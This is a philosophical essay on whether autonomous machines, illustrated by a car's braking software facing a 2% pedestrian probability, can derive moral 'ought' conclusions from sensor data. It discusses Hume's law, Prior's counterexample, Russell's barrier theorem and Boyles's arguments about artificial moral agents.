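# Can a machine get from what its sensors report to what it ought to do?

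## From a sensor reading to a statement of what to do

The is–ought problem in moral philosophy concerns the step from statements of what is the case to statements of what ought to be done. The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in *Of Vice and Virtue in general* (1740) that writers on morality take this step without explaining it. Engineers have since built machines that measure their surroundings and act on the measurements without human involvement. Some philosophers have concluded that such machines cannot make a genuine moral judgement, because their sensors collect facts and no quantity of facts amounts to an "ought".

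A car is travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour. Using signals from its camera and laser scanner, its software computes a 2% probability that a shape 30 metres ahead is a person. The shape is most likely a bin bag. At constant speed, the car will reach it in two seconds. Braking hard, at 7.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 15 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within one second. But braking hard is also dangerous, since another driver may be close behind. Should the car brake?

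### Sense, decide, act

Engineers commonly divide what happens in that second into three stages. Sensors and sensing software gather and interpret data, a control system chooses a course of action, and motors, brakes or other actuators carry it out. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe these stages in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The stages are the same in a car or a robot vacuum cleaner.

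The sense stage starts from sensor readings, which are raw measurements such as the brightness of each pixel or the fifth of a microsecond that a laser pulse takes to travel 30 metres and back. Software turns these into a list of objects with probabilities attached. The Open Simulation Interface, a data format for driving simulations, illustrates what such a list contains. Its *osi3::DetectedItemHeader Struct Reference* includes a field for the estimated probability that a detected item exists. Another page of the same standard, ASAM's *osi3::DetectedMovingObject::CandidateMovingObject Struct Reference* (2022), adds a set of candidate types for each moving object, with probabilities that sum to one on the assumption that the object exists. The car's 2% could therefore be the product of a 0.5 chance that anything is there and a 0.04 chance that it is a pedestrian, given that it is there. Other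 fields give the item's identifier, how long the sensor has tracked it and which sensors detected it, but none is for what anyone should do about it.

A state estimate is the system's whole set of probabilities for how the world is, computed from its sensor readings. It changes with every new reading. Braun, in *Decision Extensions*, a university lecture, gives the cycle for an agent that cannot observe everything relevant. The agent has a state estimate *b* and a policy π, which is a mapping from what a system has perceived to what it does. It executes the action *a* = π(*b*), receives an observation *o*, computes a new estimate from *b*, *a* and *o*, and starts again. The standard rule for the new estimate is

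b′(s′) = α · P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum on the right gives the predicted probability of each state *s*′, based on the old estimate and the action just taken. The factor P(o | s′) then weights each state by how well it fits the new observation, and α rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the next camera frame shows something like a swinging arm, which is twenty times more probable if the shape is a person than if it is not. If we ignore movement, the probability that the shape is a person rises from 2% to 29%. A second frame of the same kind raises it to 89%, but this is still only a probability about what the shape is.

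Sensor readings alone therefore don't determine a policy. Braun's model of the problem has six parts: the possible states, the possible actions, a model of how actions change states, a reward function, the possible observations, and a model of the sensors. Only the reward function grades the things that the other five list or describe, and without it the model ranks no action above any other. A reward function is one kind of value premise, which is any normative input, such as a goal, rule or weighting, that combines with descriptions to yield a conclusion about what to do. A value premise that people write in is called a specified value, but a system can also acquire one in training.

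In the decide stage, the value premise can take different forms. As SIPRI explains, a reactive control system works by if–then rules. A landmine, the crudest case, detonates if the weight on it lies between two limits. Our car might have the rule "if the probability of a person within 40 metres exceeds 1%, brake hard". A deliberative control system combines a model of the world with a value function, also known as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that sets how much it is to be preferred. The system then searches for the action that does best by those numbers. For a robot that has to pick up an object, the function might give 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for picking the object up and then dropping it.

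Somebody chose that 0.5, and somebody chose the car's 1%. The 0.5 can't be derived from any measurement of the robot's gripper. If the car's figure were 5% instead, the car would drive on with the same readings and the same state estimate.

The act stage is brake fluid and rubber. Its only importance here is that it changes what the sensors pick up next.

### Changing the facts and changing the values

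*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) describes a simulated car whose two kinds of input can be adjusted separately. The car approaches an obstacle, such as a stopped bus, that may hide a pedestrian. Its state estimate consists of weighted "particles", each a complete guess at the situation, and the probability that a pedestrian exists is the total weight of the particles that contain one. With a hundred particles of equal weight, our 2% would mean that two of them contain a pedestrian. A planner then scores possible sequences of steering and braking. The score depends on a stated preference for ordinary driving and against collisions, with a bonus for actions likely to settle whether a pedestrian is in view.

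In one set of trials, Chen and colleagues kept the car's preferences fixed and varied its starting probability that a pedestrian was present. The car collided in 75.0% of runs when that probability was zero, 29.3% at 0.2, 12.0% at 0.4 and 5.3% at 0.8. Successful passes took longer on average at 0.8 than at zero (8.7 seconds compared with 6.4). All five kinds of behaviour in the trials involved a pedestrian, so the collision rates measure the risk of a low starting probability when someone is there, but provide little evidence about the drawbacks of a high one on an empty road. They still establish that changing the car's description of its surroundings changes how it drives, even when its preferences stay the same.

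In another set of trials, the adjustment is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues held the starting probability at 0.8 and varied the share of particles to which the planner assigned an abrupt manoeuvre (a surge, a reversal or a freeze). The planner uses these imaginary manoeuvres to test its candidate actions, and they never enter the car's factual estimate. Raising the share from zero to 0.8 cut collisions from 9.5% to 2.3% and lengthened the average pass from 8.0 to 9.1 seconds. In use, the share looks much more like a value premise, a decision about how much delay a given reduction in danger is worth, even though it appears to be a statistic about how pedestrians move. Chen and colleagues recommend it to designers as a setting for the car's defensiveness.

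### Descriptive and normative statements

A descriptive statement is a claim about what is the case, such as "there is a shape 30 metres ahead" or "the probability that it is a person is 2%". It may be false, and it may be about probabilities or the future. A normative statement is a claim about what ought to be done, or about what is permitted, forbidden, good or bad.

A statement's verb is a poor guide to whether it is descriptive or normative. In *Legal Theory Lexicon*, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum (2026) considers the argument that Congress ought to raise the minimum wage because a higher one would improve the lives of low-paid workers. The argument seems to be missing a premise, that federal policy ought to aim at improving those lives. But one can supply it without the word "ought" by saying that the policy which would improve those lives *is* the most choiceworthy one. That sentence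 is normative even though it has the grammar of a description, and so is "braking is the correct response" in the case of the car. Conversely, "the train ought to be here by now" is usually just a prediction. Solum points out that sorting statements into facts and values requires a theory of what counts as each, and that theory is itself open to dispute.

The word "ought" has two uses. An instrumental "ought" depends on a goal, as in "to arrive by noon, you ought to leave now", and does not apply to anyone who does not care about arriving by noon. A moral "ought", as in "you ought not to run people over", is meant to apply whatever the driver wants.

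### What Hume found unexplained

Hume's remark closes the first section of the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. That book was published in 1740, though many later writers date the remark to 1739, when the first two books came out. In the text at Hume Texts Online, the remark comes just after an argument about wilful murder. Hume argues that however you examine the act, you will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is its wickedness. He writes, "The vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object." You find it only when you look into yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. Similarly, one could go through the car's log and find distances, speeds and probabilities, but no entry for the wrongness of driving on.

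Hume then observes that other authors reason for a while in the ordinary way, with sentences joined by "is" and "is not", until suddenly every sentence has an "ought" in it. The change is easy to miss. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, Hume asks for a reason for what seems inconceivable, "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" that are entirely different from it. He does not say outright that nobody could supply one.

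Scholars disagree about how much to read into Hume's passage on "is" and "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports that the dominant twentieth-century reading takes it as a claim about logic, that no "ought" follows from premises that contain only "is". Other readers think Hume is describing how people first acquire moral ideas, which they cannot do by reasoning alone, without feelings of approval and disapproval. On this reading, someone who already has moral ideas can infer particular moral conclusions from facts, and its supporters note that Hume often does so himself.

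The thesis of logic is now discussed as Hume's law, whatever Hume meant. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell states it as the claim that purely descriptive premises never entail normative conclusions. Premises entail a conclusion when it must be true if they are. Russell proves a version of the law that allows an exception. Philosophers still disagree about the law. Russell lists those who have endorsed some form of it and those who have rejected some form of it, and Arthur Prior and Elizabeth Anscombe are on both lists.

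### Three questions

Discussions of machines and Hume's law tend to run together the questions of production, entailment and justification.

The question of production is whether a machine can get from sensor data to an action, and plainly it can. *Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (2025) describes a system, presented by Coelingh and colleagues in 2010, that detects pedestrians with the vehicle's own sensors, warns the driver and, if necessary, applies full braking power by itself. Nothing in Hume counts against this. The mechanism still needs explaining, above all the point at which the value premise enters. Calculations of expected loss, which weight how bad each outcome would be by its probability, give one account. Written rules of the road give another, as do systems that learn their policies from human driving or from rewards.

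The car's state estimate contains the shape, the 30 metres, the 2%, the speed and the stopping distance. Together these entail "the car ought to brake" only if that statement cannot be false when they are all true. Hume's law bears directly on whether they do, as do the attempts to refute it. One attempt is John Searle's argument that a person who has made a promise ought, as a matter of plain fact, to keep it. Another is the suggestion that some observations already contain a norm. Nobody disputes that the conclusion follows if one adds the premise "a car ought to brake whenever the probability of a person in its path exceeds 1%", so the dispute is over what follows without such a premise.

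Justification concerns whether there is good reason to accept the conclusion, and an argument can entail a conclusion without justifying it. The premise "A car ought never to brake for anything less than a certainty" also combines with the 2% to entail that our car ought not to brake. The logic is valid, but the premise is appalling, so the argument gives us no good reason to accept its conclusion. People also accept a great deal on good grounds that their evidence does not entail. For example, the pixels do not strictly entail that the shape is solid. Arguments about whether anyone can check a machine's reasoning, and against what standard, are about justification.

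Some arguments start from a question about entailment and end with a conclusion about justification. In *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?*, Boyles (2024) discusses "bottom-up" systems, which acquire their standards by learning or simulated evolution, as opposed to "top-down" systems, to which designers give explicit principles. Boyles does not deny that bottom-up machines act, but argues that they collect only facts from their surroundings, that no evaluative statement follows from facts, and that their apparent moral judgements therefore lack proper moral grounding. To get from entailment to justification, the argument needs a reason to think that a learning machine has nothing to go on except the facts it collects, or that a judgement those facts do not entail cannot be well founded in some other way.

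## What Hume's law proves and what it leaves open

Hume's law is false in its simplest form. The logician Arthur Prior showed this in 1960 with an argument about tea, and later defenders have had to state more precisely what the law forbids.

### Prior's dilemma

Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's 2023 book of that name, presents Prior's argument as a dilemma. Start from a plain fact, that tea-drinking is common in England. "A or B" is true whenever A is, so we may add any alternative we like:

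*Either tea-drinking is common in England, or every New Zealander ought to be shot.*

The premise that tea-drinking is common in England entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot. If this either-or sentence is normative, a descriptive premise has entailed a normative conclusion, and Hume's law is false. If it is descriptive, we can combine it with a second descriptive premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. Together they entail that every New Zealander ought to be shot, which is normative if anything is, so the law is again false. The two premises about tea can't both be true, but this doesn't matter because they belong to separate arguments, and entailment concerns only what would follow if the premises were true.

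The tea example also works with an entry from the car's log. "There is a shape 30 metres ahead" entails "either there is a shape 30 metres ahead or the car ought to brake".

Calling the "or" sentence mixed, neither normative nor descriptive, doesn't save the law, as Humberstone explains in *A Farewell to Fragility*, a long review of the same book. The law was supposed to say that you cannot reach a normative conclusion from premises that all lie outside the normative class, whatever kind of sentence they are, and a mixed sentence is still either in that class or outside it.

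Doubting the step that strikes out an alternative, as some logicians do, does not help either. Humberstone gives a version of the argument that omits this step and assumes only that the denial of a non-normative sentence is also non-normative. If the "or" sentence is non-normative, so is its denial. That denial entails that it is not the case that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, so the law requires this conclusion to be non-normative too. The denial of this conclusion is then also non-normative, but it entails that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which the law forbids.

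Another way out is to apply the law only to simple conclusions of the form "so-and-so ought to be done". Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, finds this both too narrow and too wide. It leaves out "either Jane ought to eat tomato soup or Ange ought to buy garlic bread", which nobody should be able to derive from mere facts. And it still faces a counterexample from Gideon Rosen, who invents the verb "to flurg", meaning to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. From "Lauren is in front of children" it follows that Lauren ought not to flurg, and that conclusion is as simple as could be. (John Searle's argument about promising also turns on what a word means, but "promise" is a real word and needs separate treatment.)

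### Three repairs

Prior's arguments are valid, but nobody could use one to find out what they ought to do. Each proposed repair to Hume's law is an attempt to explain what is wrong with them.

Pigden (1989) treats Hume's law as a case of a much older idea, that you cannot get out of a valid argument what was not in its premises. If a term appears only in the conclusion, it is idle, meaning that it can be replaced without making the argument invalid. "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails "either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", and the argument would still be valid with any other predicate in place of "are hedgehogs", including one that contains "ought". On this view "ought" is not special, since the same limit applies to "hedgehogs". But Pigden then has to deny that there is any genuine logic of "ought". In such a logic, "if the car ought to brake,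 it is permitted to brake" is a logical truth and so follows from any premises, yet its normative words are not idle.

In a 1997 book, Gerhard Schurz proved a result that holds for a broad class of logics of "ought". If descriptive premises entail a conclusion containing "ought", one can replace whatever is said to be obligatory with anything else, and the premises will still entail the conclusion. The tea premise, for example, entails the disjunction whether it ends "or all New Zealanders ought to be shot" or "or all New Zealanders ought to be pampered". However, Schurz has to begin with a list of the normative expressions, and Russell objects that the two sides are often arguing about whether an expression belongs on that list.

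In *Barriers to Consequence* (2010), Restall and Russell noticed that Prior's trick also works far outside ethics. Most philosophers accept that statements about particular things never entail a statement about everything. But "this shape is a bin bag" entails "either this shape is a bin bag or every shape on the road is a bin bag", which raises the same dilemma. Restall and Russell therefore looked for a single treatment of all such barriers. They called a sentence descriptive if, wherever it is true, changing which possibilities count as morally satisfactory never makes it false. They called it normative if, wherever it is true, some such change, or the addition of further possibilities, makes it false. Prior's "or" sentence fits neither definition. It isn't normative, because no change of standards can make it false where tea-drinking is common, and it isn't descriptive, because some changes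 can make it false where tea-drinking is rare.

Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, raised two objections. The first, a technical one, is that "A is necessary" counts as descriptive on these definitions and "A is obligatory" counts as normative, but the first sentence entails the second, because what is true in every possibility is true in every satisfactory one. The second, which Vranas thought more serious, is that "Every citizen ought to vote" does not count as normative, because it means that each person is either not a citizen or ought to vote, which is another "or" sentence of Prior's kind. The same goes for "if the shape is a person, the car ought to brake". A designer would write just this sort of value premise into the car, so the law is of little use if it can't rule out deriving the premise from sensor data.

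### Russell's theorem

Russell answered both objections in the paper that proves the law, published online in November 2021. The main change is that a normative sentence need only be vulnerable to a change of standards somewhere, not wherever it is true. Restall and Russell had called their normative sentences "fragile", and the new term is "breakable". As Humberstone remarks, an ordinary vase can break, but a fragile one is far more likely to. Every sentence is now either breakable or not, so there is no third class for the "or" sentences.

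The theorem concerns models, which are simplified pictures of how things might be. A model contains a set *W* of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world. A smaller set *S*, drawn from *W*, contains the ideal worlds, which Russell calls "superb". There must be at least one. The model also specifies which basic sentences are true in each world. "It ought to be that *p*", written O*p*, is true when *p* is true in every world in *S*. "It is possible that *p*", written ◇*p*, is true when *p* is true in at least one world in *W*.

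Now keep everything in the model fixed except the choice of ideal worlds. Russell calls the result an *S*-shift of the original. A sentence is normative if it is true in some model and false in an *S*-shift of that model, and otherwise it is descriptive. The same definitions apply to a set of premises taken together. With Γ for the premises, φ for the conclusion and ⊭ for "does not entail", the theorem reads:

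Descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless that conclusion is true in every *S*-shift of every model in which the premises are true.

To prove this, suppose the "unless" clause does not hold. Then there is a model *M* in which the premises are true, and an *S*-shift of it, *N*, in which the conclusion is false. The premises are descriptive, so changing the ideal worlds cannot make them false. They are therefore still true in *N*, where the conclusion is false, so they do not entail the conclusion.

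Let Γ be everything in the car's log, and let *W* contain a world in which the car brakes and a world in which it drives on. If only the braking world is ideal, "the car ought to brake" is true. If only the other world is ideal, the sentence is false, though the log is unchanged. The "unless" clause does not apply, because this shift makes the conclusion false. So the log does not entail that the car ought to brake. By the same reasoning, it does not entail the opposite.

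Better sensors would not change this result. Even if the probability were 89% or certainty instead of 2%, one could still choose the world in which the car drives on as the ideal one. That standard would be monstrous, but it is logically possible. Adding the 1% braking rule as a premise does change the result. The rule can be true under one choice of ideal worlds and false under another, so the premises as a whole are no longer descriptive. The theorem then doesn't apply, and the argument is valid.

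This answers both halves of Prior's dilemma. The "or" sentence is normative because its truth depends on the choice of ideal worlds when tea-drinking is rare. When we derive it from the fact that tea-drinking is common, the "unless" clause applies, since that fact makes the sentence true under every choice. When we use it to conclude that New Zealanders ought to be shot, one of our premises is already normative.

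One worry, which Humberstone discusses along with Russell's reply, is that the "unless" clause makes the theorem trivial, so that it amounts to "facts never entail an ought, unless they do". Russell replies that the clause sets a stronger condition than entailment, since the conclusion has to be true in all the *S*-shifts as well as in the models of the premises. That is right about the clause taken alone. But when the premises are descriptive, every *S*-shift of a model in which they are true is another model in which they are true. Entailment then already guarantees the extra condition, so the clause holds in exactly the cases where the entailment does. The theorem is still useful as a test. We can find out whether some facts entail an "ought" by keeping the facts fixed, varying the ideals, and checking whether the "ought" stays true in every variation.

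Singer explains why an "ought" that passes the test can't settle what to do. Rachel has not decided whether she ought to give to charity. We can represent her state of mind by all the pairs she has not ruled out, each combining a possible world with a standard for action. Since she is undecided, at least one pair calls for giving and at least one permits not giving. Suppose she meets a valid argument whose purely descriptive premises she already accepts. Both pairs fit the premises, because descriptions rule out only worlds, not standards. Since the argument is valid, both pairs also fit its conclusion, so she accepts it and is as undecided as before. An engineer who accepts the car's log but can't choose between a threshold of 1% and one of 5% is in the same position.

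### How facts can rule out a duty

Suppose a person steps out 10 metres in front of our car. Even with hard braking, the car needs 15 metres to stop from its present speed, so it cannot stop within 10. Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. So it is false that the car ought to stop within 10 metres. The premises are a speed, a deceleration and a distance, but the conclusion is about what the car ought to do.

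George Mavrodes put this problem to defenders of Hume's law in 1964. If *p* is impossible, then *p* is not obligatory (¬◇*p* entails ¬O*p*), so a fact seems to entail a conclusion about duty. One could reply that this conclusion isn't normative because it only denies a duty. Russell finds this reply inadequate because the same reasoning shows that whatever is unavoidable is permitted, and that conclusion contains no denial.

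The "unless" clause covers this case. Let *W* contain only the futures open to this car at this moment, with these brakes. In none of them does it stop within 10 metres. Ideal worlds have to come from *W*, so the car doesn't stop in time in any of them, however we choose them. "The car ought to stop within 10 metres" is therefore false under every choice, and its denial is true. Facts about what is possible limit which worlds can be ideal under any standard, so they can rule out a duty without favouring one standard over another. Someone who rejects "ought implies can" will allow ideal worlds that are not possible. The inference then fails, and this case is no longer an exception to Hume's law.

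This rules out very little. The car may still have a duty to brake, since braking over those 10 metres would cut its speed at impact from 54 kilometres an hour to about 31. It also doesn't excuse the car's earlier speed. At 12 metres per second, the car could have stopped in 9.6 metres. Standards can differ on whether it ought to have been going that slowly, because it could have slowed down earlier.

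The models have one odd result, the same one Vranas pointed out. If the car cannot avoid passing the 10-metre mark, it passes the mark in every ideal world, so it "ought" to pass it. Logicians disagree about whether what is necessary should count as obligatory, and Vranas mentions "2 + 2 = 4" as an awkward case. Either way, an "ought" of this kind cannot guide action, because no other action is possible.

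### Barriers that learning systems cross every day

Russell derives four other barriers from the same general theorem by varying something other than the ideals. The barrier between particular and universal comes from adding things to the model. Pigden's example is "all the Cambridge spies fled to Russia", which is true in a model containing only Burgess and Maclean but false once we add Blunt and Cairncross, who stayed in the West. The barrier between past and future comes from replacing the actual future with another possible one while keeping the past the same. This barrier has exceptions like those to Hume's law. For example, if the car cannot stop within 10 metres, it follows that it will not stop in that distance, just as it follows that it has no duty to.

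Russell argues in *Barriers to entailment* (2023) that the case for Hume's law is as strong as the case for these other barriers. The comparison also limits what the law can prove. Nothing in the car's log entails that the shape will still be there in two seconds, and no number of labelled pedestrian images in the software's training data entails that the next shape with a swinging arm is a pedestrian. A learning system makes both inferences by relying on the assumption that new cases will resemble old ones, which no sensor reading entails. We don't conclude from this that the car can't make predictions. So anyone who argues from Hume's law that a machine can't make moral judgements, as Boyles does, has to explain why a gap in entailment rules out moral judgement but not prediction.

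Pigden argues that some philosophers are wrong to take Hume's law as showing that values are not facts, or that normative statements are neither true nor false. Facts don't entail an "ought" for essentially the same reason that the past doesn't entail the future, and nobody infers from the barrier between past and future that statements about the future are not factual. Some philosophers do deny that such statements are true or false yet, but on other grounds. The theorem doesn't support the view that values are facts either, because Russell's models require a set of ideal worlds and work equally well whether that set represents a truth about morality or somebody's preferences.

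### Do the facts fix what ought to be done?

One objection to the law starts from supervenience, the widely accepted thesis that there can be no moral difference without some other difference. If two cars have the same speed, brakes, shape ahead and traffic behind, and are alike in every other descriptive respect, it can't be that one ought to brake and the other ought not. A complete description therefore seems to fix what the car ought to do. According to the objection, if the description makes the "ought" necessary, then the description entails the "ought".

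Pigden answers that the connection, if there is one, is not logical. Supervenience implies that some statement of the form "if the facts are thus, the car ought to brake" is necessarily true, but not that it is *logically* true. Similarly, many philosophers hold that water is necessarily H₂O, but "there is water in the glass" does not logically entail "there is H₂O in the glass". People had to discover the connection by experiment.

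This answer depends on what "must" means when we say that a conclusion must be true if the premises are. Russell means that the conclusion is true in every model where the premises are true, including models with strange ideals. Someone who counts only what is possible in the fullest sense, and who thinks the correct moral standard could not have been different, can say that a complete description does entail the "ought". In that wider sense the law fails, but this doesn't help the car decide what to do. Rules with thresholds of 1% and 5% both satisfy supervenience, because each treats identical cars identically, so supervenience can't determine which rule is right.

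### Support without entailment

All these results concern deductive arguments, in which the premises guarantee the conclusion. They leave open whether descriptive evidence could at least make it *probable* that the car ought to brake.

Singer doubts that any general law bars non-deductive arguments from going from "is" to "ought". Whether such an argument is good depends on the rules of some non-deductive logic, and one could write down a silly logic that allows the step from "snow is white" to "Rachel ought to donate to charity". A barrier might hold for particular systems, such as the rules for generalising from instances, but one would have to show it for each system separately. Russell's proof doesn't carry over to inductive arguments, because it refutes an argument by producing a single model with true premises and a false conclusion, and an inductive argument can be good even if such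 a model exists. For example, the evidence for a pedestrian may be good even though in many models the shape looks like a pedestrian and is not one.

So one can hold that facts support an "ought" in the way that past observations support a forecast. Suppose we think it 50% likely that a driver ought to brake at a 2% chance of a person ahead, and that careful drivers brake in such cases 80% of the time if they ought to and 40% of the time if not. We then watch a careful driver brake. We can reasonably apply the rule that the car uses to update its state estimate, and this observation raises the probability that drivers ought to brake from 50% to 67%.

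The 80% and 40% figures describe how closely careful drivers' conduct follows their duty. A camera can measure how often people brake, but not how often they brake when they ought to, unless somebody has already sorted the cases by whether the driver ought to brake. By Russell's test, a claim about how closely conduct follows duty is normative, because its truth changes with the choice of ideal worlds. The starting figure of 50% was also about a duty. The argument therefore still has a value premise, but it is now in the probabilities instead of a rule about braking, which makes it harder to see.

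A defender of non-deductive support can reply that forecasts also depend on an assumption, that the future will resemble the past, and that we don't call them groundless for it. This seems right as far as it goes, and it is enough to block any quick step from "not entailed" to "not justified". But the two assumptions differ in a way that matters to the engineer. People who disagree about when a car should brake all assume that brakes will work tomorrow as they did today, but they don't all assume that careful drivers are a good guide to duty. The camera will also show within two seconds whether the shape was a person, while no later frame will show who was right about duty.

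## The argument that sensing machines cannot make moral judgements

Robert Boyles, a philosopher at De La Salle University in Manila, has argued for years that Hume's law is an obstacle to "artificial moral agents", machines that can reason about moral questions and decide them. The argument goes back to a doctoral dissertation, *Problems on the implementations of artificial moral agents and the singularity* (2015). Boyles later applied it to autonomous weapons (2021), top-down systems (2022) and bottom-up systems (2024). With its premises numbered, it runs roughly as follows:

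1. An autonomous system senses, decides and acts, and what it senses is the input to what it decides.
2. Sensing supplies only facts.
3. To make a moral decision, the system has to reach a statement about what ought to be done.
4. No such statement follows from facts alone.
5. Therefore the system's apparent moral judgements lack proper grounding.

Premise 4 is Hume's law, which Russell's theorem supports for any conclusion that a change of ideals could make false. Some people doubt premise 2 because they think some observations already contain a norm. Premise 3 has to be about judgement, since a car can brake without forming a statement. Most of the argument's problems come from premise 1, although it looks like a simple claim about engineering.

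### From weapons to learning machines

The 2021 paper *Hume's Law as Another Philosophical Problem for Autonomous Weapons Systems* builds on the three stages that SIPRI describes. Suppose a drone's camera shows a man carrying a long object towards a checkpoint. To make a moral decision, the drone has to get from this image to "this man may be attacked" or "this man may not be attacked". Boyles concludes that if the drone can complete the three stages only by inferring such a statement from facts, its apparent judgement has no ethical value.

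Boyles considers two ways to avoid this conclusion. Prescriptivists hold that moral judgements are prescriptions, more like commands than descriptions, and a programmer can give a machine commands. Boyles replies that a system of prescriptions may have no ethical worth, and that ordinary computer programs are systems of this kind. This is true, but it shows only that prescriptions aren't enough for ethical worth, not that a machine with the right prescriptions must lack it. Descriptivists hold that an "ought" can be derived from facts, as John Searle tried to show using the example of promising. Boyles replies that Searle's derivation still relies on "ought" claims.

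For top-down systems, Boyles uses J. Storrs Hall's division of an artificial mind into a world model and a utility function (*Ethics for Self-Improving Machines*, 2011). The world model contains everything the machine objectively knows, and the machine uses it to predict the effects of its actions. In our car, the world model would hold the shape, the 2% and a forecast of what happens if the car brakes or drives on. The utility function would rank a dented bumper above a dead pedestrian.

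Hall calls this model simplistic. Only programs for limited domains such as chess keep the two parts separate, and in any realistic machine they would be intertwined, as they are in people. Hall still recommends the division as an ideal, because an agent whose preferences don't fit a single utility function will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with and less money.

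Boyles objects that there is no way to harmonise the utility function with the world model, because doing so would mean inferring an "ought" from facts.

In Boyles's view, bottom-up systems have only the facts they collect from their surroundings. Even a system that adapts to local customs learns only what people do, while ethics concerns what they ought to do. A 2025 paper in Boyles's list of *Publications* extends the question to hybrid systems, which combine written principles with learning.

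### A second input

Hall's division answers Boyles's objection. A designer wrote the car's utility function, so the car doesn't have to infer it from its world model. Harmonising the two parts just means using both. The car uses its world model to forecast a possible dent if it brakes and a possible death if it drives on, ranks these prospects with its utility function, and takes the action with the better one. This argument has a normative premise about which prospect is preferable, so Hume's law doesn't rule out its normative conclusion.

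Premise 1 is therefore true if it means that sensing is one input to deciding. But Boyles's conclusion follows only if the premise means that sensing is the only input, which is false. The argument does show that the value in a machine's decision must come from somewhere other than its sensors.

In *Hume's guillotine and intelligent technologies*, Saariluoma (2021) draws the line in much the same place. Hume's problem is not crucial for "weak ethical AI", which applies ethical rules that people give it, but it is hard for "strong ethical AI", which would derive new ethical principles by analysing data. Saariluoma nevertheless denies that the problem is a real obstacle, arguing that emotion and cognition always work together in the human mind. But if emotion supplies the value, the value still doesn't come from facts alone, which is close to what Hume thought.

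The second input is easier to miss in learning systems. Boyles describes bottom-up designers as rewarding a machine whenever it behaves in a morally meritorious way, so somebody has decided which behaviour is meritorious before the learning starts. Suppose engineers train our car with a large penalty for each collision and a small one for each needless stop. These penalties are a value premise that came from the engineers rather than the car's sensors. A system that can only watch how people behave is worse off, because the same behaviour fits many different preferences.

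Boyles could reply that, for the machine, a penalty is one more fact. The statement that the car's memory contains the figure 1% only describes the car, and it doesn't follow that the car ought to brake, just as the fact that a burglar has a plan doesn't entail that anyone ought to carry it out. This is Boyles's best answer, and it is right about stored figures. But people don't usually reason from the fact that they hold a value. Someone who thinks that promises ought to be kept reasons from "promises ought to be kept", not from "I believe that promises ought to be kept". Similarly, the car applies its threshold to the 2% without using the fact that it has a threshold as a premise. One can still doubt that applying a number amounts to holding a value, but that doubt is about what it takes to have a mind, and Hume's law has no bearing on it.

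### Arbitrary or circular

If a designer gives a machine its values, the choice of those values needs a justification, such as a reason to follow Confucian ethics and not utilitarianism or the ethics of care. Boyles argued in 2022 that choosing an ethical theory at random leads either to circularity or to an arbitrary assignment of values, and in 2024 that bottom-up systems have the same problem. Natural law theorists believe people can discover moral standards in nature, but a machine that tried to do this would still have to choose among several natural law theories.

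The charge can be supported by considering the reasons a designer might have for picking a theory. If there is no reason, the choice is arbitrary. If the reason is a plain fact, then under Hume's law it cannot justify the choice on its own. If the reason is a value, it either comes from the chosen theory, which makes the choice circular, or comes from elsewhere and needs a reason of its own.

Asking the public does not avoid the problem. Boyles discusses Seth Baum's (2020) work on machines that would combine the ethical views of a whole society. Somebody has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. For our car, this means deciding whether children's views count, whether to ask people when a car should brake or observe how they drive, and how to combine the views of cautious and impatient people. Baum concludes that designers will find it hard not to impose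 their own convictions. Boyles adds that a machine left to make these decisions would have only facts to base them on.

Boyles also considers a proposal by Shaw and colleagues (2018) to accept a machine's learned principles if they are robust, consistent, universal and simple. Boyles thinks this still amounts to preferring one theory to another. The car example supports this view, since "brake at 1%" and "brake at 5%" are equally consistent, universal and simple.

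So Boyles is right that no amount of data can determine which theory to choose. *Justifiability and AI* makes nearly the same point, that the facts available for training a model cannot determine which ethical principle to adopt. It draws the milder conclusion that people should not hand this choice to a machine, at least for now. That leaves open whether a machine can act well on a principle people have chosen for it.

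The charge of arbitrariness also applies to far more than ethics. We can ask why anyone should trust the car's camera, then why anyone should trust the tests of the camera, and ancient sceptics used this pattern of questioning against every kind of knowledge. If the lack of a final, unquestionable reason made the 1% threshold groundless, it would make the 2% probability groundless too. A threshold can also be supported by good reasons without being proved correct. An engineer can defend a threshold of 1% against one of 50% by pointing to the people who would die under the second. Defending 1% against 1.2% is harder, and that choice may well be arbitrary, as a voting age is. The choice between moral theories often makes no practical difference. A utilitarian, a Confucian and a Kantian would all have the car brake for somebody who is certainly there when the road behind is empty.

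Boyles's best answer is that the theories differ in exactly the hard cases, and a 2% chance with traffic behind may be one of them. Olson, who also works on machine ethics, accepts that a machine must ground the norms it picks up from others in moral first principles, which Olson calls the norm grounding problem. Olson argues that designers need at least one prescriptive theory for this. Such a theory gives a bottom-up system the premise it lacked, but Olson doesn't say which theory to use, so Boyles's question about that choice remains unanswered.

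### Children learn through their senses too

A small boy learns that hitting is wrong when he hears "no", sees his sister cry and notices his father's face. All of this reaches him through his eyes and ears. If the senses supply only facts, premises 2 and 4 apply to him as much as to the car. Then either nobody's moral judgements are properly grounded, and machines are no worse off than we are, or something besides sensing grounds the boy's judgement, and we need to know why a machine can't have it too.

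Boyles invites this objection by comparing the way bottom-up systems learn to the socialisation of children. He makes the comparison in *A Case for Machine Ethics in Modeling Human-Level Intelligent Agents* (2018) and repeats it in the 2024 paper.

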